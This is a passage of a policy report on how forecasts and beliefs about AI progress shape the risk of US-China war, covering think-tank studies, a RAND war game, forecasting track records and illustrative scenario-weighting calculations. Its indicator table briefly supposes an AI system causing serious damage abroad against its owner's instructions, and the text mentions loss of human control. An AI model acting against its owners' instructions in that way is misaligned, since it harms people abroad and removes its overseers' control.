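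Part of this disagreement comes from the two authors' forecasts. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A small model shows why this matters. Suppose that each year of ambiguity brings an average of 0.01 serious crises, and that haste brings 1/T crises in all, where T is the number of years until AGI. (The numbers are illustrative.)

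| Years until AGI | Crises from ambiguity | Crises from haste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Someone who expects AGI in 20 years should want to speed up, and someone who expects it in two years should want to slow down, even though they agree about both dangers.

But the model favors Kreps's argument by assuming that a year of ambiguity is equally dangerous at any speed of progress. When progress is fast, a government whose information is six months old has missed more. If doubling the speed also doubles the danger of each ambiguous year, ambiguity causes 0.20 crises whether AGI takes 20 years or two, so acceleration has no benefit to offset the risk from haste.

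Kreps's argument depends most on the premise that AI progress stays visible as it speeds up. She assumes that rivals can follow it through published tests, the scale of training and similar signs. Yet she also says that developers hide meaningful progress in private code and data, where outsiders can't easily assess it. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival keeps secrets may put itself at a disadvantage, and suggests starting with small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and auditing hardware.

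Knowing more about a rival makes a rivalry more stable only if the information is reassuring. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had learned, correctly, that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike. Uncertainty can also restrain governments. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and a government that recognizes how little it knows may decide to wait.

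Brundage's argument depends instead on the premise that competition makes developers careless faster than standards and inspections can improve. He thinks good standards are possible, and he shares some of Kreps's remedies, such as tracking computing power. He would add advance notice of major new models and audits that check compliance without exposing secrets. He and Kreps differ mainly over whether such measures can keep up with competition.

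Two kinds of evidence would help to separate their views. If Kreps is right, rivals' estimates of one another should converge as AI progress accelerates. If Brundage is right, safety testing should become shorter or less thorough, and serious accidents more common. As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly withheld models far more powerful than their public ones, so faster progress has come with less visibility, which weakens Kreps's argument. Many of their employees also reportedly doubt that these models can be released safely. A company that withholds a model for this reason is not neglecting safety to release it sooner, which counts somewhat against Brundage's argument. It may still be neglecting safety in other ways, since it can use the model in its own research.

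### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

Much of what officials say about AI is meant for voters, investors or foreign governments, so it is weak evidence of what they believe in private. President Trump's slogan about winning AI is one example. In a more formal statement in 2024, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But this was only advice, and US chip sales to China suggest that the government has not fully accepted it.

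Evidence of planning might include a budget for attacking or defending data centres, orders to disperse them, or a list of signs that would trigger action. No public evidence shows that either government has a plan to attack the other's AI laboratories, though any such plan would be secret.

An example from August shows how easily outsiders can mistake advice for planning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of how AGI could affect the US-China rivalry. The study discusses attacks on Chinese data centres as an extreme option, but it formally recommends only a scenario exercise in which officials would explore when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026), a German news report, carried the headline that the United States should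 bomb China's AGI data centres. A Chinese official who read only that headline might conclude that Washington was preparing for war.

The CNAS study is fairly sceptical that AGI would bring automatic victory. It argues that the state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes be unworkable. It also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. This advice makes sense only if the second country can catch up, so CNAS evidently doesn't expect the first to win permanently.

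CNAS compares four interpretations of what China is doing and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become one. Mueller suggests two reasons why Chinese leaders might not want to attack American AI even if they expected AGI. They might think China would be better at using what the Americans invented, or they might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. If they hold either belief, many American forecasts overstate how much Chinese leaders fear coming second.

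More research exists on what the Chinese and US governments believe about nuclear weapons. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, finds that widening perception gaps increasingly shape nuclear relations between the two countries, more than deliberate strategy does. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* describes one such gap, in which each country fears that the other will use nuclear weapons first, although neither relies on a first-use strategy. According to the essay, a no-first-use pledge would probably not be believed, and openness about concrete matters, such as short-range nuclear weapons, may help more.

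Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, wants "rationally employable, limited options that advantage us" for managing nuclear escalation in a conventional war, as quoted in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026). Washington can describe this as deterrence, but Beijing could reasonably see preparations to use nuclear weapons first, which helps explain why such fears persist. In July China carried out its third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and another in 2024. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the test highlighted continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces. *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong* (Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard, 2026) similarly warns about misreading rivals' plans for first use.

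Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes American and Chinese experts as highly sensitive to changes in each other's policies and technology, but less sensitive to changes in their own. Americans who worry about China's growing arsenal, for instance, need to understand how Chinese experts see American missile defences. The same habit probably extends to AI, so Americans and Chinese may each regard their own country's new models as commercial products and the other's as possible weapons.

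Better information about technology may not be enough to change such views. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials increasingly insist on stabilising the political relationship before they discuss nuclear issues. Tiedens (2026), in *Risks of Racing*, studied how Russia and China would perceive a nuclear build-up by the United States and its allies. She found that US actions have relatively little effect on their perceptions of threat, because domestic politics and long-standing distrust shape those perceptions.

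A calculation shows how distrust has this effect. Suppose Beijing is 90% sure that Washington wants to dominate China. Washington then does something restrained, which a peaceful government would be three times as likely to do as an aggressive one. Beijing's estimate should fall only to 75%. If it had started at 50%, the same act would have reduced it to 25%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

If Tiedens's finding also holds for AI, each new model will probably alarm Beijing less than some forecasters expect, and a few gestures will probably do less to calm it than some people hope. But the finding may not hold, because Chinese leaders have had decades to form a view of American nuclear weapons, while their views of AGI are newer and may be easier to change.

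### What beliefs do in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. In the first turn, they learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support.

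The players could not be certain that China's timetable was realistic or that the company had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly, and to assess whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. In the meantime they relied on their own opinions, so their advice varied.

- Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.
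- Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's.
- Players who put more weight on the threat to humanity would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Players' beliefs about how much time they had also mattered. These beliefs depended partly on how they defined AGI, so two officials could read the same report and disagree about whether the crisis had begun.

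This is useful evidence that people who agree on the facts of a crisis will give different advice if they disagree about AI. It doesn't show that changing someone's belief would change their advice. The players brought their beliefs with them, and someone who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend confrontation. All the players were also on the American side, so none could react as the Chinese government. Small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in war games, according to a critical article in War on the Rocks, and this game had only six runs.

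A better test would assign beliefs at random. Organisers could give every group the same intelligence, then tell half of them that experts expect a lead in AI to last and the other half that experts expect it to vanish within months. Some tabletop exercises already assign beliefs. In one, the players representing China had to treat both American dominance and the loss of human control as unacceptable, while the other players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to. But without a comparison group, the exercise can't show how much the assigned beliefs mattered.

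### Should advisers warn leaders about powerful AI?

Clark sees a dilemma for advisers who want to tell leaders how powerful AI may become. If beliefs about AI can start a war, spreading them is risky. The alternative he describes is to mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI creates stability when it arrives.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends partly on how likely the danger is. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a probability p that AI will prove decisive. If it does and nobody has warned the leaders, the expected harm is 50, because they will be unprepared. If someone has warned them, it is 20. But a warning also causes an expected harm of 5 by making war more likely, whether or not AI proves decisive. Warning is better when 50p is greater than 20p + 5, which means when p is above about 17%. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

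Silence looks worse because companies will still tell leaders about AI, often to win contracts or avoid regulation. And if leaders learn about the danger only when a laboratory announces a breakthrough, they will have to form their beliefs during a crisis. The players in Two Moonshots were in roughly this position, and one of their main conclusions was that the government needed to understand the technology before a crisis.

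The effect of a warning also depends on what leaders are warned about. Frelinger and Mueller blame an all-out race on the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A warning that people may lose control of AI has a different effect, at least in Two Moonshots, where the players most worried about this were the ones willing to make a deal with China. An adviser could therefore explain that AI may become very powerful, but that a lead may not last and states could probably still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If wording the warning this way halved the extra risk of war in the small model, it would be worthwhile whenever p was above about 8%.

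According to Perry World House, concern about military AI and AI safety has already led to some cooperation and helped produce modest progress in reducing nuclear risks, at a time when traditional arms control is failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear forces may now be easier to reach than those on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI.

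Warnings also compete for attention. Biddle complains that the technology industry is so absorbed in imaginary doomsdays that it overlooks the danger from the AI the US military already uses. He is too dismissive of the risks from future systems, but officials do have limited time, and the hours they spend on superintelligence leave fewer for deciding how analysts should label chatbot output.

A public report written to persuade the US government to take AGI seriously will also have readers in Beijing, who may interpret it as a statement of American intentions. A private briefing avoids this problem but leaves the two governments with different beliefs. Advisers could reduce both problems by giving experts from the two countries the same briefing, including the evidence that a lead in AI would not be decisive.

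## How reliable are these forecasts, and how can they be combined?

Forecasts about AI and war combine predictions about how AI will develop with predictions about how states will respond. Analysts can check the predictions about AI against new test results every few months, but they have very little to check the predictions about war against.

### The record on AI

Over the past two years, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take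 six to 18 months.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
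| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

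Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes, so it would be wrong to assume that today's forecasts are too slow by the same amount.

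The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. When its survey opened on April 20, the best models could complete 90-minute software tasks 80% of the time, and the median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed on May 11, METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

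Assuming AGI arrives this century, the same experts forecast it for 2050 and the superforecasters for 2047. Nothing so far refutes those dates. The survey defines AGI strictly, requiring AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But their forecast for eight months ahead nearly came true in three weeks, so they probably deserve less trust about a date 24 years away.

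How reliable forecasts appear also depends on which predictions one scores. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small, unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims it can find, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it gives some reason to be wary of those whom politicians are most likely to hear.

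### Why a surprise about tests is not a surprise about war

Todd's results don't support the conclusion that forecasters have also underestimated AI's military and political effects. The FrontierMath score was nearly three times the forecast, the share of work tasks was about 1.4 times the forecast, and forecasters were right about GDP and jobs. These forecasts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but the errors seem smaller for what AI has changed than for what it can do. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this, since AI's effects are delayed until people and institutions adapt.

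The record on GDP covers only 18 months, and it would not reveal a secret cyberweapon. A forecaster who badly underestimated AI's abilities may still have been right about its effect on armies. It is also unclear whether correcting that error should raise or lower a forecast of war. If AI is both improving faster and easier to copy than expected, the pressure for a preventive attack may be lower.

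METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

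The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The survey asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that AI progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained. With 18 participants, this result is only suggestive, and none of the events was a war. But if the pattern holds, resolving the disagreement about AI progress will leave much of the disagreement about stability unresolved.

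### Why forecasts of war are hard to score

Nuclear-armed great powers have gone almost eight decades without fighting a full-scale war against each other. That record is consistent with very different levels of risk. If the chance of such a war were 2% per decade, the probability of eight decades without one would be 85%. At 4% per decade it would be 72%, and at 15% it would be 27%. Kempkey and colleagues write that the Cold War's base rate of zero reflects "successful, and sometimes barely successful, management" of a risk that was high throughout. They decline to estimate the risk of great-power war.

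No past case involves AGI, so forecasters must rely on analogies, such as Osiraq or the early nuclear monopoly, and their conclusions depend heavily on which ones they choose. Many forecasts also can't be scored, even in principle. *AI 2027* describes military moves around Taiwan but gives no probability for them, and a claim like "pressure to strike will increase" can't be tested. A forecast of what would happen if one country gained a lasting lead can be scored only if a country gains one.

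Long-range political forecasting has a modest record. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, scored judgements that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise may help just as unevenly in forecasts about AI and great powers. Someone who understands AI laboratories might forecast how long a lead will last better than others can, but have no advantage in forecasting how Beijing will react to it.

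AI may soon do some of this forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. The questions that matter for AI and war are conditional ones, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", and it is still unclear whether AI forecasters can handle them. They would also have to learn from the same eight decades of history as human forecasters.

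### Numbers for war and catastrophe

Numerical forecasts of great-power war conditional on AI progress are very hard to find. Most available surveys cover either war or AI, but not both.

For a March report, Open Nuclear Network (2026) and the Swift Centre asked expert forecasters how likely a nuclear exchange between the United States and China was by 2030. The forecasters put the chance at 1.3% overall, 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region, and 1.1% if it did not. These figures imply that the forecasters gave deployment roughly a 9% chance, since 9% of 3.4 plus 91% of 1.1 is about 1.3.

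The report calls deployment the most consequential "risk amplifier", but we can't tell from the figures how much of the extra danger deployment would cause, because a crisis over Taiwan could lead to both the deployment and the war. Forecasts that depend on AI have the same weakness, because the two governments may already distrust each other more in a world with very fast AI progress.

An earlier study by Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked experts and superforecasters what would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which had an estimated 25% chance of happening by 2030, would roughly double it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) is closer to this report's subject. It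 asked professional forecasters from the website Metaculus to judge measures that might reduce nuclear risk between the United States and China as AI enters nuclear command, but it deals with how states use AI, not how fast AI improves.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to a forecast that depends on AI's trajectory. In May and June, the institute asked AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

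| AI progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, an argument close to Miles Brundage's. But these figures are not forecasts of war, since a war between great powers could be terrible and still kill far fewer than one person in ten. The slow and rapid cases also don't specify whether one country is ahead.

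Surveys of foreign policy experts give much more alarming numbers. Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts* (2025) reports that 40% of those polled by the Atlantic Council expected a world war within ten years. This share of respondents can differ greatly from the average probability they would give. If 40% of them put the chance at 51% and the rest at 1%, the average forecast would be 21%. A later edition, the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), drew on nearly 450 experts and covered both a war over Taiwan and AI that matches human abilities. Even if respondents who expected one also tended to expect the other, the correlation might reflect only a gloomy temperament.

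### Combining three worlds

Forecasters who disagree about AI can still put their views into one calculation. They list the possible worlds, give each a weight (the probability that it is the real one), estimate the risk of war in each, then multiply and add. This example uses three worlds and a period of ten years. (All the weights and war risks are illustrative.)

| World | Weight | Risk of great-power war | Contribution to the total |
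|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 60% | 2% | 1.20 points |
| Fast progress, easy catching up | 25% | 4% | 1.00 point |
| Fast progress, a lasting lead | 15% | 15% | 2.25 points |
| Total | 100% | | 4.45% |

About half the total comes from the least likely world, the one with a lasting lead, so forecasters can't ignore that world just because they think it's improbable. Moving 15 points of weight from gradual progress to a lasting lead raises the total to 6.4%, while moving them to fast progress with easy catching up raises it only to 4.75%. With these numbers, pace matters much less than whether a lead lasts. Todd's record is a good reason to give gradual progress less weight, but it isn't evidence about which of the two fast worlds should get that weight.

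The calculation also shows that people can agree on the total risk but disagree about where it comes from. Suppose Ann makes the first change and gets 6.4%. Ben keeps the original weights but worries more about false alarms and overtrusted chatbots, so he puts the risk under gradual progress at 5% instead of 2%. His total is 6.25%. Both would tell a minister "about 6%", but Ann would recommend watching the laboratories and Ben would recommend retraining intelligence officers. A third forecaster might accept Ann's weights but share James Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence, and so put the risk under a lasting lead at 5%. This forecaster's total would be 3.4%, which is lower than the original total even though this forecaster takes superintelligence more seriously.

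A figure like 4.45% looks far more exact than it is. The 15% is a guess about a situation that has never existed. If the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the total could range from about 3% to 8%. The 2% under gradual progress is an average over very different cases, including one in which modest AI becomes able to find submarines. The total also doesn't measure the danger from AI, since Taiwan would be a source of risk without it. Splitting the three worlds into Sullivan and Feldman's eight would make the guesses more specific, but it would require guessing eight weights and eight war risks.

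### Two dice and a missing number

Andrew Lohn, who warned with Edward Geist in 2018 that AI could weaken nuclear stability, thinks a single probability is the wrong way to express such risks. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. Those sides alone suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the evidence guarantees only one star, and as many as four of the six sides could have one. Lohn calls the lower figure, one-sixth, Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the upper figure, four-sixths, Plausibility, which is how much the evidence against the outcome leaves open.

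He suggests describing a risk with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. For the die, that is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or one-third.

Two analysts could therefore both put the risk of war under a lasting lead at 15% and mean different things. For illustration, one might have the numbers 0.15, 0.85 and 0, which mean she thinks she knows everything relevant and the rest is chance. The other might have 0.015, 0.085 and 0.9, which also give 15% but mean he thinks he knows almost nothing. More intelligence about China would help him a great deal but wouldn't help her.

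Forecasters who give very different probabilities may also disagree less than they appear to. Lohn cites two groups whose estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.1% and 25%. He shows that both could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much more confidence in the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would show whether this was the case. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

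This is good advice and easy to follow, but it has limits, some of which Lohn admits. Experts have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities, and the different rules for combining several experts' answers can give strange results. A government choosing between two policies still has to weigh one danger against another, which is hard without something like a probability.

Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce alarmingly high Plausibility and so motivate more aggressive policy. That may be welcome for AI safety rules, but it could also raise the risk of war. If Chinese officials heard that American domination was 90% plausible, they might attack.

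*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes the more radical objection that nobody can list all the possible harms of frontier AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete. The table of three worlds has this defect, because its weights add up to 100% only if no other world is possible. A forecaster could add a fourth world called "something else", but would have no idea what risk of war to assign it.

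### Policies for more than one world

A government that doesn't know which world it is in can sometimes choose a policy that works tolerably in all of them. In this illustrative comparison, better-protected nuclear communications cut the risk of war by a quarter in every world. Threatening to attack a rival's AI nearly halves the risk in the world where one country keeps a lasting lead, but raises it by two percentage points in each of the others.

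| Policy | Total with weights of 60, 25 and 15% | Total with weights of 30, 20 and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 4.45% | 8.9% |
| Protect nuclear communications | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Threaten to attack a rival's AI | 5.1% | 6.4% |

With the original weights, the threat is worse than doing nothing. It is slightly better than doing nothing when a lasting lead is as likely as not. A government that isn't sure of its weights should protect its communications. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies on the same reasoning. So does the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which offers five scenarios for testing policies, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

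*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that officials should prepare for a crisis over AI whether or not they expect one, and treat every strategy with humility. It points out that American leaders foresaw many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Ukraine but had no plans for the hardest versions of them. Although the paper's title seems to recommend something else, a robust policy can include preparing for the worst case, but not acting as if it had already arrived. The threat in the table shows the harm that acting this way could do.

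### Signs that should change the weights

Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* that almost all of the foreign policy experts they surveyed considered the future of frontier AI highly uncertain. Forecasters could reduce this uncertainty if they decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Each sign below is evidence mainly about one of the six premises.

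| Premise | Observable sign | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | Weight moves from gradual to fast progress |
| Ceiling | Leading models stop improving for a year at work that is hard to check, despite more computing power | Weight moves towards gradual progress |
| Durability of a lead | China takes more than 14 months to match an American model, longer than at any time since 2023 | Weight moves towards a lasting lead |
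| Conversion into military power | A navy repeatedly tracks well-hidden submarines in exercises with the help of AI | The risk of war under a lasting lead rises |
| Visibility to rivals | The two countries begin to inspect each other's largest data centres | The risk of war falls if the gap proves small, but may rise if it proves large |
| Human control | An AI system causes serious damage abroad against its owner's instructions | The risk of accidental war rises, but so does the chance of an agreement |

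Only the signs for pace, ceiling and durability shift the weights of the three worlds, because the worlds don't differ in the other premises. The other signs change the risk of war within a world, though a forecaster could split each world further so that these signs shift weights too. The questionnaire for Brandt and Segal's survey, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*, included another useful sign about durability, an open-source release that matches the best models, which would shift weight towards easy catch-up.

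Vision of Humanity cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had essentially closed. But the gap measured in months, which is a better indicator of how durable a lead is, has not closed.

How far a sign should move the weights depends on how likely it would be in each world. Suppose that a 14-month gap has a 10% chance of appearing under gradual progress, 5% if catching up is easy and 50% if a lead lasts. Seeing it would raise the weight of a lasting lead from 15% to 51%, and the total risk of war from 4.45% to 8.8%. A sceptic might reply that export controls on chips could easily produce such a gap under gradual progress, and put that chance at 40% instead of 10%. For the sceptic, the weight of a lasting lead rises only to 23%. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

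People should write down such estimates before the evidence arrives, because afterwards everyone can explain why it fits their view. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) proposed a similar method for linking measurable trends to policy scenarios. Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools to negotiate bets of this kind and stake their reputations on them.

Some signs will come too late for policymakers to change course. The Federation of American Scientists advises them to ask whether evidence is likely to arrive in time, and whether they can get it sooner. Observing a 14-month gap takes at least 14 months, and an intelligence explosion might be over in six. The sign about month-long research projects could appear earlier, but it only indicates the pace of AI progress, so it can't distinguish the world with a 4% risk of war from the one with a 15% risk. Earlier evidence about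 durability would have to come from how secure the laboratories are, for instance whether China has stolen the weights of the newest models.
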